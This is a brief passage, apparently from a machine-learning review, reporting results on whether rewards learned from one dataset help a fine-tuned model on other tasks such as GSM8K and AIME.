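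The evidence on new tasks is mixed. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards learned from one dataset to choose among a fine-tuned model's answers on another, and accuracy improved in every combination they tried. For example, a reward learned from MMLU-Pro with Llama raised accuracy on GSM8K by 7.7 points, compared with 12.1 for one learned from GSM8K itself. On AIME, a much harder maths competition, training on the learned rewards made little difference. Fine-tuning scored 3.5 percent on the 2024 problems and 3.1 percent on the 2025 problems, while the R-AIRL versions scored between 2.2 and 4.3 percent.
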